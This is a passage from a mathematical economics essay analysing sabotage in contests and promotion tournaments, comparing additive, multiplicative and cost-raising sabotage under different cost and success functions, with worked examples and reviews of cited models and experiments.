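| 1.5 | 2 | 32 | 30 | 2.0% | 7.3 |

Klunover solves the case r = 1 and proves that the equilibrium exists for values of r up to 1. The row for r = 1.5 is outside that range, but the equilibrium still holds there, although it breaks down at much higher values. Doubling the prize to 160 at r = 1 raises productive effort from 22 to 42 but leaves sabotage at 2. Doubling θ, the effectiveness of sabotage, to 2 raises sabotage to 2.83, which destroys 5.66 units of the rival's output.

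A more decisive contest shifts the mix of spending towards productive effort. Greater decisiveness raises the value of removing a unit of a rival's output, but it also raises the value to the rival of replacing that unit, and the cost of replacing it stays the same.

In this equilibrium, sabotage leaves effective efforts and the chances of winning unchanged, but it makes each competitor worse off by 2.67, which is 2 for repairs and 0.67 for its own sabotage. With a prize of 10 and r = 1, each would expect a payoff of 5 − 4.5 − 0.67, or about −0.17, and would do better to stay out. The claim that sabotage does not depend on the prize therefore holds only for prizes above some minimum.

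Klunover uses this model to ask whether unscrupulous people get ahead. Two "hawks", who are willing to sabotage, and two "doves", who refuse on principle, compete for one promotion in two rounds. Each hawk faces a dove in the first round. In a final between a hawk and a dove, both have an effective effort of 20 and an even chance of winning. But whoever the opponent is, a hawk expects 0.67 less from the final than a dove would, because the hawk spends effort on sabotage that the opponent offsets. Doves therefore gain slightly more from reaching the final, so they try harder in the first round.

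Klunover puts the probability that a dove wins the promotion at 0.534, but his own first-order conditions give 0.509. The dove is still favoured, but by less than one percentage point over an even chance. Lazear had expected hawks to fill the upper ranks of organisations where promotion depends on winning. Klunover's reversal requires that repairing damage gets no harder for a dove as she does more of it, which seems unlikely for someone who is already working long hours. Doves are common, however. In an experiment by Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) that Klunover cites, only about half the participants who could gain by sabotage chose it.

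### Rising marginal costs and additive luck

When luck is added to effort, a constant unit cost of effort cannot determine a positive common level of effort. The return to one more unit of effort at a tie is Vg(0), where V is the prize and g(0) is the density of net luck at zero. This return is the same whether both competitors have made an effort of 10 or 1,000. With a prize of 100 and normally distributed net luck with a standard deviation of 10, g(0) is 0.0399 and the return is 3.99 per unit. If effort costs 1 per unit, each competitor gains by raising effort from any tie, and if it costs 5, neither gains by starting. The first-order condition can hold at a tie only if the unit cost is exactly 3.99, and then it holds at every tie.

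The ratio form avoids this problem because its return at a tie, rV/(4b), falls as both competitors spend more. With additive noise, diminishing returns have to come from somewhere else. Konrad (2007), in *Strategy in Contests*, makes the cost of effort sufficiently convex, so that each extra unit costs enough more than the last. Klunover instead lets performance rise with the square root of effective effort, so he can keep the unit cost constant.

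The simplest convex costs are quadratic. Let effort cost ½c_x x² and sabotage ½c_s s², so that c_x and c_s are now coefficients and the marginal costs are c_x x and c_s s. For two equal competitors the first-order conditions are

$$V g(0) = c_x\,x \qquad\qquad \theta V g(0) = c_s\,s$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{s}{x} = \frac{\theta\, c_x}{c_s}$$

A larger prize or a smaller spread of luck raises effort and sabotage in the same proportion. With V = 100, θ = 1 and both coefficients equal to 1, halving the standard deviation of net luck from 20 to 10 doubles both effort and sabotage from 1.99 to 3.99. Each competitor's own spread of luck, σ, then falls from about 14.1 to about 7.1.

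At these values, sabotage exactly cancels effort, so effective effort is zero and luck alone decides the contest. This outcome is stable only if output can fall below zero. If it can't, a competitor who expects sabotage to cancel their work is better off making no effort. A higher cost of sabotage removes this problem. With c_s = 4, effort stays at 3.99 and sabotage drops to 1.00. With the wider spread of luck, they are 1.99 and 0.50.

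The fixed ratio of sabotage to effort does not require luck to be additive. Under the ratio form with V = 100, θ = 1, c_x = 1 and c_s = 5, effort is 5.59 and sabotage is 1.12 at r = 1. At r = 1.5, effort is 6.85 and sabotage is 1.37. Sabotage is one-fifth of effort in both cases, as the formula predicts.

In these symmetric equilibria, the cost curves determine how the mix of effort and sabotage responds to decisiveness. Suppose the marginal cost of effort is proportional to x^m and that of sabotage to s^n. By the rival-cost condition, when effort rises by 1 percent, sabotage rises by about m/n percent. If the unit cost of effort is constant, m = 0 and sabotage does not change. If both costs are quadratic, m = n and the mix does not change. A more decisive contest shifts the mix towards sabotage only if m is larger than n, that is, if the marginal cost of effort rises proportionally faster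 than that of sabotage. This could easily happen where people are already working near their limits but can still increase sabotage without much difficulty.

### Lazear's tournament and the pay gap

In Lazear's model, workers compete under a rule of this kind, with the pay gap as the prize V. As Amegashie describes the model, effort and sabotage both increase with the gap. Narrowing the gap therefore reduces both, and Lazear did not claim that this always raises output.

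The cost curves determine which effect is larger. Since each worker's output, apart from luck, is x − θs, a small increase in the pay gap changes it by

$$\frac{db}{dV} = g(0)\left[\frac{1}{c_x''(x)} - \frac{\theta^2}{c_s''(s)}\right]$$

where c_x″ and c_s″ measure how quickly the marginal costs rise. Output falls when the marginal cost of effort climbs steeply and that of sabotage does not. Under quadratic costs the bracket is a constant, so either every increase in the gap helps or every increase hurts. To get a best pay gap somewhere in between, m has to be larger than n.

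For example, using illustrative numbers rather than Lazear's, let effort cost x³/3 and sabotage cost 2s², with θ = 1 and g(0) = 0.04. Then x² = 0.04V and 4s = 0.04V.

| Pay gap V | Effort | Sabotage | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 225 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

A firm with a pay gap of 225 gets no more output than a firm with a gap of 25, even though its workers put in three times the effort. Cutting the gap from 225 to 100 would raise output by a third.

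The pay gap V and the density of luck at zero, g(0), affect both workers' choices of effort and sabotage only through their product, Vg(0). Doubling the pay gap therefore has the same effect on effort and sabotage as halving the spread of luck. An employer that measures performance more precisely will get more sabotage unless it also narrows the pay gap.

Amegashie also passes on some of Lazear's suggestions for making sabotage harder or removing the reason for it. Firms can keep rivals for the same job apart, or recruit from outside, because it is hard to sabotage someone who has not yet joined the firm. Before its break-up, AT&T usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries. Lazear thought this was because candidates who all worked at head office sabotaged each other more. For senior jobs, he thought bonuses for individual output might work better than prizes for rank,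 because they give nobody a reason to harm a colleague.

### When only the total is costly

So far effort and sabotage have had separate costs, so doing more of one has not made the other more expensive. But if both use up the same working day, the cost should depend on their total. Amegashie sets out a model of this kind in an appendix. Output is x_j − s_i plus luck, θ is 1, and each competitor's cost is C(x + s), which rises at an increasing rate. In a symmetric equilibrium the condition for effort is

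$$V g(0) = C'(x + s)$$

and the condition for sabotage is the same equation. The model therefore determines only the total, x + s. If competitors could not sabotage, the condition would be Vg(0) = C′(x), and productive effort would equal that same total. Every unit of sabotage thus replaces exactly one unit of productive effort.

With V = 100, net luck of standard deviation 10 and C equal to half the square of total effort, total effort is 3.99. Splitting it into 3.99 of productive effort and 0 of sabotage is an equilibrium, and so is splitting it into 2 and 1.99. The model determines how much productive effort sabotage displaces, but not how much sabotage there will be, because it assumes that an hour of either activity is equally burdensome and changes the gap in output by the same amount. Nobody would sabotage if θ were slightly below 1, while contestants would only sabotage if it were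 slightly above.

One-for-one crowding out therefore depends on assumptions about costs. With separate quadratic costs and additive luck, effort is Vg(0)/c_x whether or not sabotage is possible, so there is no crowding out. With a constant unit cost of effort and the ratio form, sabotage makes competitors work more because they replace the output they lose. Theory alone does not support the general claim, which surveys of the field tend to make, that sabotage reduces productive effort.

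Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, keeps the shared cost but has a definite level of sabotage. The difference, as Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, sets out in comparing Chen's assumptions with his own, is that in Chen's model output is linear in a worker's own effort while the damage from sabotage has diminishing returns. For two equally able workers, write the damage as D(s), so that b_j = x_j − D(s_i). An hour of effort adds one unit to a worker's lead and an hour of sabotage adds D′(s), and both hours cost the same. A worker who does some of each must therefore be at the point where

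$$D'(s) = 1$$

A contestant who uses both productive effort x and sabotage s chooses s so that D′(s) = 1, where D(s) is the output the rival loses. This condition doesn't depend on the prize or the spread of luck. For example, if D(s) = 4√s, then D′(s) = 2/√s and sabotage is 4. Suppose the cost of effort is (x + s)²/8 and net luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With a prize of 100, total effort is 15.96, of which 11.96 is productive. If the prize falls to 50, productive effort falls to 3.98 and sabotage stays at 4.

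Amegashie notes that in Chen's model effort rises with the prize while sabotage does not, and that this result depends on a linearity assumption and is not general. The assumption is that each hour of effort adds the same amount of output. If extra hours of work became less productive, a worker pursuing a bigger prize would find sabotage relatively more attractive and would do more of both. Similarly, sabotage is constant in Klunover's model because the rival can always replace a lost unit of output with the same amount of extra effort. In Chen's model an additional hour does become more burdensome as the prize rises, but this applies equally to effort and sabotage, so it doesn't favor either.

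### Does sabotage rise with the prize?

The models disagree about whether sabotage changes with the prize, which experiments can test. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), whose work Amegashie reviews, had groups of four people compete in a tournament by choosing levels of effort and sabotage. Both rose with the winner's prize. Several other experiments found that sabotage increases as the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes widens, and that participants acting as employers respond by narrowing the gap. These results count against any model in which sabotage is fixed. They are weaker evidence about the shape of real costs, because the experimenter sets the participants' cost schedule.

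In football, effort and sabotage have real costs. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared how teams played in a league that had raised the value of a win with how the same teams played in a competition whose incentives had not changed. Attacking effort and sabotage both rose, but the number of goals did not change, as would happen with additive sabotage if the extra damage cancelled the extra effort. Teams also became more conservative once they were ahead, and defending a lead by itself reduces scoring. A model with a single simultaneous choice cannot capture this change in play. On balance, the evidence favours models in which sabotage rises with the stakes, and therefore increasing marginal costs of effort, but it does not show whether the share of sabotage also rises.

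### When there is no balance

The rival-cost condition needs a marginal cost of sabotage that can adjust to match the rival's cost of repair. If sabotage and effort both have constant unit costs, the condition holds only when c_s = θc_x, which would be a coincidence. If c_s is below θc_x, i gains from more sabotage as long as j's effective effort is positive, because j values its last unit of effective effort at c_x and i can therefore gain θc_x by spending c_s.

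Under the ratio form, this means that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. Take a prize of 100, r = 1, θ = 1 and c_x = 1, and let sabotage cost 0.8 per unit. Without sabotage, each competitor would make an effort of 25 and expect a payoff of 25. One of them could instead spend 20 to destroy all of the other's output and win with a token effort, for a payoff of almost 80. The victim would then have no reason to make any effort, but if it made none, the attacker would have no reason to sabotage it.

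Raising c_s just above θc_x does not restore a balance either. At c_s = 1.2, the first unit of sabotage loses money, since it costs 1.2 and brings in 1, but wiping out all 25 units of the rival's output costs 30 and wins a prize of 100. Returns to sabotage increase as the rival's remaining output shrinks, so a competitor can lose on the early units and gain overall. To deter both sides, c_s must be at least 3 when r = 1. It must be at least 5 when r = 0.5, because competitors make less effort in a less decisive contest and there is less to destroy. A contest that depends more on luck can therefore be more vulnerable to one competitor wiping out the other's output.

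Wiping out the rival has an extreme payoff in the ratio form but not with additive luck, which leaves even a competitor with no effective effort some chance of winning. Additive luck creates a different problem when the unit cost of sabotage is constant. If the return at a tie is 3.99 per unit and each unit always costs 2, both sides keep increasing sabotage until something outside the model stops them, such as a budget or a floor on output.

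Reducing a rival's effective effort to zero can also upset equilibria in which sabotage has a rising marginal cost. Klunover adds sabotage, at a total cost of s³/27, to his earlier example with square-root output and a prize of 20. The rival-cost condition gives sabotage of 3, and in a final between two hawks, each makes an effort of 4 and expects 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Klunover treats this as an equilibrium, but a hawk can do better by raising sabotage from 3 to 4. This reduces the other's effective effort from 1 to 0 and gives the hawk a 0.595 probability of winning, worth 11.9. After subtracting 4 for effort and 2.37 for sabotage, the hawk expects 5.53. The first-order conditions don't rule out this deviation because they cover only small changes. A square root is steepest near zero, so the last reduction in effective effort lowers the rival's output the most.

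According to Münster, most papers on sabotage assume that an interior equilibrium exists, in which every competitor chooses a positive amount of each activity. He works out the exact conditions for such an equilibrium under one cost function and finds that the competitors must not differ too much in ability. If they do, an analysis based on first-order conditions may be misleading.

Some real sabotage takes almost no effort. In an experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), which Amegashie describes, people did a clerical task and then privately rated the quantity and quality of each other's work. They could underrate a competitor without penalty or extra effort, so the only limits on sabotage were the bottom of the rating scale and the raters' scruples. Participants expected to be underrated and made less effort from the start.

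## When sabotage scales down a rival's output or raises its costs

Subtracting a fixed amount per unit of sabotage suits a saboteur who deletes finished work or burns stock. Other damage grows with the size of the target. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, as Chowdhury and Gürtler recount. The more orders the rival took, the more there was to cancel. Damage like this is closer to multiplicative sabotage:

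$$b_j = \frac{x_j}{1+\theta s_i}$$

The share of j's output that sabotage destroys is

$$D = \frac{\theta s_i}{1+\theta s_i}$$

With θ = 1, one unit of sabotage destroys half of the rival's output and four units destroy four-fifths. To replace the lost half, a rival that works 10 hours needs another 10, and one that works 25 needs another 25. Under the rival-cost condition, sabotage continues until its last unit costs as much as repairing the damage would cost the rival. Harder-working rivals therefore attract more sabotage, which was not the case under additive sabotage with a constant cost of effort.

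### Constant unit costs

Under the ratio form, the odds between two competitors who can both sabotage are

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \left(\frac{x_i\,(1+\theta s_i)}{x_j\,(1+\theta s_j)}\right)^{r}$$

and the returns to the two activities follow from the logarithm of the odds, as before:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{r\,p_i(1-p_i)}{x_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\theta}{1+\theta s_i}$$

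Two equal competitors each win with probability one half, so p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/4. Multiplying by the prize and setting each return equal to its unit cost gives

$$x = \frac{rV}{4c_x} \qquad\qquad 1+\theta s = \frac{\theta r V}{4c_s}$$

Effort is the same as in a contest without sabotage. The second equation has a solution with positive sabotage only if rV is greater than 4c_s/θ. Below that point even the first unit of sabotage costs more than it brings in, and both competitors leave it alone. Above it, dividing x by 1 + θs gives effective effort:

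$$b = \frac{c_s}{\theta c_x}$$

Neither r nor V appears in this expression. Once sabotage has started, a more decisive contest makes both competitors work harder, but the added sabotage destroys all of the extra output. With V = 100, c_x = 1, c_s = 5 and θ = 1, sabotage begins at r = 0.2.

| Decisiveness r | Effort | Sabotage | Effective effort | Sabotage as share of spending | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
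| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0% | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 37.5% | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 5 |

Sabotage spending divided by effort spending equals D, the share of output destroyed. At r = 1, this ratio is 20/25, or four-fifths. Since D is always below 1, sabotage always takes less than half of total spending in this model. The equilibrium holds only up to r = 1.1, because above that each competitor would expect a loss.

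In the additive example from Klunover, sabotage stayed at 2 for every r. If we keep his numbers (a prize of 80, a unit cost of effort of 1 and a sabotage cost of s³/12) but let sabotage scale output down with θ = 1, the rival-cost condition becomes s²(1 + s)/4 = x. As r goes from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, effort still goes from 10 to 20 to 30, but sabotage rises from 3.12 to 4 to 4.62. The levels of sabotage are not comparable across the two models, because a unit of sabotage has a different effect in each, but the responses to r are. There is no threshold in this example because a threshold requires the first unit of sabotage to have a real cost, and under his cost function it costs almost nothing.

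The additive contest had no pure-strategy equilibrium when both activities had constant unit costs, because a low-cost enough attack could wipe out the rival's whole output. Multiplicative sabotage cannot do this, since each further unit removes less output than the one before and no finite amount removes all of it.

Raising the cost of sabotage helps both competitors. If c_s doubles to 10 at r = 1, sabotage falls from 4 to 1.5, effective effort doubles to 10 and each competitor's expected payoff rises from 5 to 10. Above the threshold that payoff is

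$$\pi = \frac{(1-r)V}{2} + \frac{c_s}{\theta}$$

At r = 1 the first term vanishes, so a prize of 200 leaves the competitors no better off than a prize of 20, the level at which sabotage starts. Competitors who could set the prize themselves would have no reason to set it above 20. Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* studies a different contest, in which two unequal contestants first choose the prize they will aim for, knowing that a higher target makes their own productive effort more expensive, and then choose effort and sabotage at constant marginal costs. Chung finds that they never sabotage each other in equilibrium. Sabotage in the models above may therefore depend on somebody else having fixed the prize, as an employer or a patent office does.

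### A second way to multiply one's own effort

The odds formula multiplies x_i by 1 + θs_i, so with only two players, dividing the rival's output by five improves i's chances as much as multiplying i's own output by five. In the example, a competitor with 25 units of effort and 4 of sabotage has the same odds as one with 125 units of effort and no sabotage, but the first combination costs 45 and the second 125.

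Write z = x(1 + θs) for this combined effort. The contest is then an ordinary Tullock contest in z, and sabotage matters only because it makes z cheaper. A competitor who wants a given z will look for the cheapest mix of x and s, which costs

$$C(z) = \begin{cases} c_x z & \text{if } z \le \dfrac{c_s}{\theta c_x} \\[2mm] 2\sqrt{\dfrac{c_x c_s z}{\theta}} - \dfrac{c_s}{\theta} & \text{if } z > \dfrac{c_s}{\theta c_x} \end{cases}$$

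The competitor produces small amounts of z through productive effort x alone, at a cost of c_x per unit. Above the threshold, it raises x and sabotage s together, and the cost grows only with the square root of z. With the numbers above, 5 units of z cost 5 and 125 units cost 45.

In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu, Riyanto and Wang (2024) use a similar conversion to show that their two-player contest is equivalent to a standard Tullock contest with a nonlinear cost function that depends on the players' own choices. They also prove that the contest has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. The cost function above illustrates the method for the simple case b_j = x_j/(1 + θs_i), and its square root need not appear in their model.

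If w is the square root of z, the odds are (w_i/w_j)^{2r}, and above the threshold w has a constant unit cost. A contest with sabotage and exponent r therefore gives competitors the same marginal incentives as a more decisive contest without sabotage, with exponent 2r. In the example at r = 1, each competitor spends 45 when sabotage is possible and 25 when it is not, so sabotage raises their combined spending from 50 to 90 percent of the prize.

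Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010), in *Multi-activity contests*, reach a similar conclusion for contests in which players can improve their chances through several activities, or "arms". Restricting one arm tends to reduce the share of the prize that players waste, because it makes the contest less decisive. They also find that a restriction increases effort on the remaining arms if and only if it makes the contest more balanced. A contest between two equal competitors is already balanced, and in the example a ban on sabotage leaves productive effort at 25. Banning sabotage may therefore not make people work more, though it would stop their work from being destroyed.

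These results depend on Arbatskaya and Mialon's rule, which multiplies the activities together, so a player has to do some of each. Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, objects that this becomes less realistic as the number of activities grows. A political campaign can succeed without negative advertising, for example. He adds the activities instead, and finds that extra ones lower total spending because players substitute cheaper activities for more expensive ones. If the prize is 100, r = 1, and a second activity costs 1 per unit and contributes the square root of the amount spent, his solution implies that each player spends 24.75 in total, slightly less than the 25 it would spend with one activity. Adding multiplicative sabotage raised the same 25 to 45.

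Hausken's objection has less force against sabotage, because a competitor who does none multiplies its effort by 1 rather than 0. But it does apply to productive effort, since a competitor with x = 0 loses however much damage it does. Liu and colleagues defend that feature with the example of an election, where a candidate who wins by attacking an opponent still has to show voters what he believes and hopes to achieve. This defence seems reasonable for elections with two serious candidates, but it is weaker when the prize goes to the last remaining competitor.

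### Units, logarithms and what "scaling" means

Taking logarithms of effective effort turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\ln b_j = \ln x_j - \ln(1+\theta s_i)$$

The ratio form depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the contestants' effective efforts. So the contest just solved is also a contest with additive sabotage and a logistic difference form, when effort is measured as X = ln x and sabotage as S = ln(1 + θs). In these units the linear costs become exponential, with the cost of effort changing from c_x x to c_x e^X and the cost of sabotage from c_s s to (c_s/θ)(e^S − 1).

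Giebe and Gürtler (2026) prove a general result of this kind for a competitor's own effort and skill. They characterise the contests that are strategically equivalent to Lazear and Rosen's additive tournament. These include contests in which effort and skill multiply, so within this class additivity is a choice of units with no economic content of its own. Their theorem does not cover sabotage, but the logarithms above suggest that something similar holds there, at least when luck multiplies effort, and that whether sabotage subtracts from output or scales it down means little until one specifies how costs rise and how luck enters. To choose between the models, one would need to know both how a saboteur does damage and how the victim's cost of recovering changes as its effort grows.

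### Rising costs and additive luck

Is the tilt towards sabotage an accident of the ratio form? The rival-cost condition does not depend on the success function, so it can answer this. For multiplicative sabotage, the extra effort that offsets one more unit of sabotage is θx/(1 + θs). With quadratic costs, ½c_x x² for effort and ½c_s s² for sabotage, the condition for two equal competitors is

$$c_s\,s\,(1+\theta s) = \theta c_x\,x^2$$

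Dividing by x² and rearranging gives the ratio of sabotage to effort:

$$\frac{s}{x} = \sqrt{\frac{c_x}{c_s}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\theta s}{1+\theta s}}$$

The second square root, √D, starts near 0 when there is little sabotage and approaches 1 as sabotage grows, so s/x rises towards a ceiling of √(c_x/c_s). With additive sabotage and the same costs, the ratio was fixed at θc_x/c_s.

The success function still determines how much effort there is. With additive luck, where g(0) is the density of net luck at a tie, the condition for effort is

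$$\frac{V g(0)}{1+\theta s} = c_x\,x$$

One more unit of x is worth less to a sabotaged competitor, because only a fraction 1/(1 + θs) of it survives. The table compares additive with multiplicative sabotage as the spread of net luck shrinks, using V = 100, θ = 1, c_x = 1 and c_s = 4.

| Standard deviation of net luck | Additive: effort | Additive: sabotage | Additive: s/x | Multiplicative: effort | Multiplicative: sabotage | Multiplicative: s/x |
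|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.28 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 7.98 | 1.99 | 0.25 | 3.46 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

In the multiplicative columns, the ratio s/x rises toward a ceiling of 0.5 as luck decreases, but a fourfold cut in luck raises it by less than half.

Multiplicative sabotage also discourages effort here. With a spread of 10, each competitor's effort falls from 3.99 when sabotage is impossible to 2.28 when it is possible. Under the ratio form, it did not affect effort, because shrinking both competitors' output in the same proportion does not change the ratio between them. So whether multiplicative sabotage reduces productive effort depends on the success function, although the rival-cost condition does not depend on it.

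Models with additive luck require rising marginal costs of effort here too. If the unit cost of effort were constant and luck followed a bell-shaped distribution, a contestant who cut effort slightly from a tie would save more than the lost chance of winning is worth.

The comparison with additive sabotage extends to other cost curves. Suppose again that the marginal cost of effort is proportional to x^m and that of sabotage to s^n. The rival-cost condition becomes c_s s^n(1 + θs) = θc_x x^{m+1}, and when effort rises by 1 percent, sabotage rises by about

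$$\frac{m+1}{n+D}\ \text{percent}$$

The figure for additive sabotage was m/n. The numerator has an extra 1 because a bigger output gives the saboteur more to destroy, and the D in the denominator reflects diminishing returns to scaling down an output that has already shrunk. When the two marginal costs rise at the same rate (m = n), the formula gives more than 1 percent because D is below 1, so the mix shifts towards sabotage. If the marginal cost of sabotage rises much faster than that of effort, the mix shifts towards effort. In the multiplicative version of Klunover's example, where m = 0 and n = 2, sabotage per unit of effort fell from 0.31 to 0.15 as r rose from 0.5 to 1.5.

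### Pay gaps under multiplicative sabotage

With constant unit costs, an employer can raise output per worker by widening the pay gap only until the gap reaches 4c_s/(θr). Beyond that threshold, a wider gap increases sabotage but not output. In the example at r = 1, output is 5 at pay gaps of both 20 and 100.

Liu and colleagues find that an employer with equally able workers can still reach the first-best outcome if sabotage is sufficiently ineffective or costly. Lazear and Rosen used that term for the efficient level of effort in a tournament without sabotage. A low θ or a high c_s raises the threshold at which sabotage starts, so the employer can set a large pay gap without causing any. If the first-best is out of reach, the best pay gap shrinks as sabotage becomes more effective and grows as its marginal cost rises.

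Liu and colleagues also find that an employer should sometimes tolerate sabotage, when it is ineffective but relatively inexpensive. The constant-cost example cannot produce this result because output there stops rising once sabotage begins, but the result is possible if the marginal cost of sabotage rises. For example, if sabotage costs ½c_s s² with c_s = 5, while the unit cost of effort, θ and r all stay at 1, a pay gap of 100 gives effort of 25, sabotage of 1.79 and output of 8.96. A gap of 200 gives effort of 50, sabotage of 2.70 and output of 13.5. Output grows by half even though sabotage grows too, so an employer might accept the extra sabotage. Liu and colleagues attribute their result partly to the pay gap being their employer's only instrument. An employer who could also make sabotage harder would have less need to tolerate it.

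Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found an unchanged number of goals in football, which additive sabotage fits only if the extra damage happened to cancel the extra effort. Multiplicative sabotage with constant unit costs predicts unchanged output at every prize above the threshold. This favours the multiplicative model only slightly, because more cautious play by leading teams could also explain the result.

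### Raising a rival's costs

Sabotage can also make a rival's output more expensive to produce without damaging the finished output. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that industrial economists have analysed this as "raising rivals' costs" since Salop and Scheffman (1983). Amegashie's 2013 survey quotes an office example from John Dvorak, an editor at *PC Magazine*. A friend of Dvorak's won promotion after breaking into the company's messaging system, reading everyone's memos, sabotaging his workgroup's shared software and tampering with the appointment calendars. His colleagues could still do their jobs, but each task took longer.

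Amegashie (2012), in *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests*, models a contest in which players choose sabotage first and productive effort second. Sabotage raises the rival's marginal cost of productive effort, so the rival exerts less of it, but sabotage does not enter the success function. The order of moves is essential because if players chose both at once, sabotage could not influence the rival's choice of effort, and neither would have a reason to sabotage.

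Amegashie finds that nobody sabotages when the prize is below a certain threshold, and productive effort rises with the prize. Above the threshold, productive effort stays constant and only sabotage grows. The ratio of sabotage to productive effort therefore rises with the prize, which he considers consistent with contests where people turn to dirty tricks when the stakes are high.

The reason for the plateau shows up in a version with any exponent r. This version assumes that sabotage raises the unit cost in a straight line, and it extends the argument from the prize to decisiveness. Let s_i raise j's unit cost to

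$$k_j = c_x(1+\theta s_i)$$

In the second stage both players know the two costs. The first-order condition for player i is r p_i(1 − p_i)V/x_i = k_i, and j's is the same with the labels swapped. Since p_i(1 − p_i) equals p_j(1 − p_j), both spend the same amount of money on effort:

$$k_i x_i = k_j x_j = r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,V$$

The player with the lower unit cost gets more effort for that money, and the odds are (k_j/k_i)^r. Subtracting the spending from the expected prize, player i takes from the second stage

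$$V\left[\,p_i - r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Now go back to the first stage and consider two equal players who are level. Raising the rival's unit cost by 1 percent raises i's chance of winning by r/4 of a percentage point. The amount i spends on effort hardly changes, because p(1 − p) is flat at its peak, so nearly all of the gain in probability turns into money at the full value V. One unit of sabotage raises k_j by a fraction θ/(1 + θs) of itself. The first-order condition for sabotage is therefore

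$$\frac{rV}{4}\cdot\frac{\theta}{1+\theta s} = c_s$$

This is the same equation as in the contest with multiplicative sabotage. Sabotage starts when rV passes 4c_s/θ, and beyond that 1 + θs = θrV/(4c_s). Each player spends rV/4 on effort at a unit cost of c_x(1 + θs), which buys

$$x = \frac{rV/4}{c_x(1+\theta s)} = \frac{c_s}{\theta c_x}$$

Once players sabotage each other, a higher prize or a sharper success function raises each player's spending on effort and the unit cost of effort in the same proportion, so effort stays the same. With r = 1 and the earlier numbers, a prize of 10 gives effort of 2.5 and no sabotage, and a prize of 20 gives effort of 5 and still no sabotage. At a prize of 100, sabotage is 4, which raises the cost of a unit of effort from 1 to 5, so the 25 that each player spends on effort buys 5 units. At a prize of 200, sabotage is 9, a unit of effort costs 10, and each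 player's spending of 50 still buys 5 units.

At these equilibria, the two models differ only in what x stands for. Spending, sabotage and payoffs are the same, and Amegashie's productive effort equals effective effort in the multiplicative model. Hours worked would rise with the stakes, while finished output would level off. Amegashie also notes in his survey that raising a rival's costs is equivalent to changing how much the rival values the prize. A player with a unit cost of 5 and a prize of 100 makes the same effort as one with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 20.

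In *Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts*, Minchuk models a symmetric contest between two players who can sabotage each other by directly lowering the rival's chance of winning or by raising the rival's marginal cost. Only raising the rival's cost changes productive effort, so Minchuk concludes that an organiser who can monitor sabotage need only monitor that kind. This seems right when direct sabotage influences the judge, such as lying to a manager about a colleague, because the colleague's work is unharmed. It would be bad advice when direct sabotage damages the work itself. In the multiplicative contest above, for example, hours stayed at 25 but sabotage destroyed four-fifths of what those hours produced.

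How far should one trust the plateau? It needs a constant unit cost of sabotage. If sabotage instead costs ½c_s s², the first-stage condition becomes c_s s(1 + θs) = θrV/4, and productive effort is

$$x = \frac{c_s\,s}{\theta c_x}$$

Effort then rises with sabotage, and the ratio s/x is fixed at θc_x/c_s. With c_s = 5 and r = 1, raising the prize from 100 to 200 raises sabotage from 1.79 to 2.70 units and effort from 8.96 to 13.5. Effort no longer levels off, and the ratio no longer rises. Amegashie's claim that sabotage offsets part of the extra effort a bigger prize would bring is more robust than his stronger claim that it offsets all of it.

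There is little evidence on cost-raising sabotage. Drago and Garvey (1998), cited in Amegashie's survey, found that workers in Australian manufacturing were less willing to help each other when the gains from promotion were high. Withholding help is a fairly pure case of raising a colleague's costs, so the finding supports the idea that this kind of sabotage rises with the prize, but it doesn't show whether productive effort levels off. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory tournaments, both effort and sabotage rose with the winner's prize. This fits the rising-cost version better than the one in which productive effort levels off, though the experimenters had chosen the cost schedules.

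### What a more decisive contest does, by type of damage and cost

The table covers two equal competitors in a pure-strategy equilibrium. "Quadratic" means the marginal cost rises in proportion to the activity. The rows with a constant cost of effort assume the ratio form, and the other rows also hold for additive luck. In every row, a bigger prize has the same effects as greater decisiveness.

| What sabotage does | Cost of effort | Cost of sabotage | Effort | Sabotage | Sabotage per unit of effort |
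|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts from output | Constant | Constant | No equilibrium with sabotage | No equilibrium with sabotage | – |
| Subtracts from output | Constant | Quadratic | Rises | Unchanged | Falls |
| Subtracts from output | Quadratic | Quadratic | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
| Subtracts from output | Steeper than quadratic | Quadratic | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Scales output down | Constant | Constant | Rises | Zero until rV = 4c_s/θ, then rises | Rises once sabotage starts |
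| Scales output down | Constant | Quadratic | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Scales output down | Quadratic | Quadratic | Rises | Rises | Rises towards √(c_x/c_s) |
| Raises the unit cost of effort | Constant before sabotage | Constant | Rises to c_s/(θc_x), then stays there | Zero until rV = 4c_s/θ, then rises | Rises once sabotage starts |
| Raises the unit cost of effort | Constant before sabotage | Quadratic | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |

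## Uneven contests and contests with many rivals

Two equal competitors stay level in equilibrium however decisive the contest is, so greater decisiveness always increases the gain from another unit of effective effort. When competitors are unequal, greater decisiveness also makes the result more certain, and beyond some point neither side gains much from another unit of effort or sabotage.

### More decisiveness at a fixed gap

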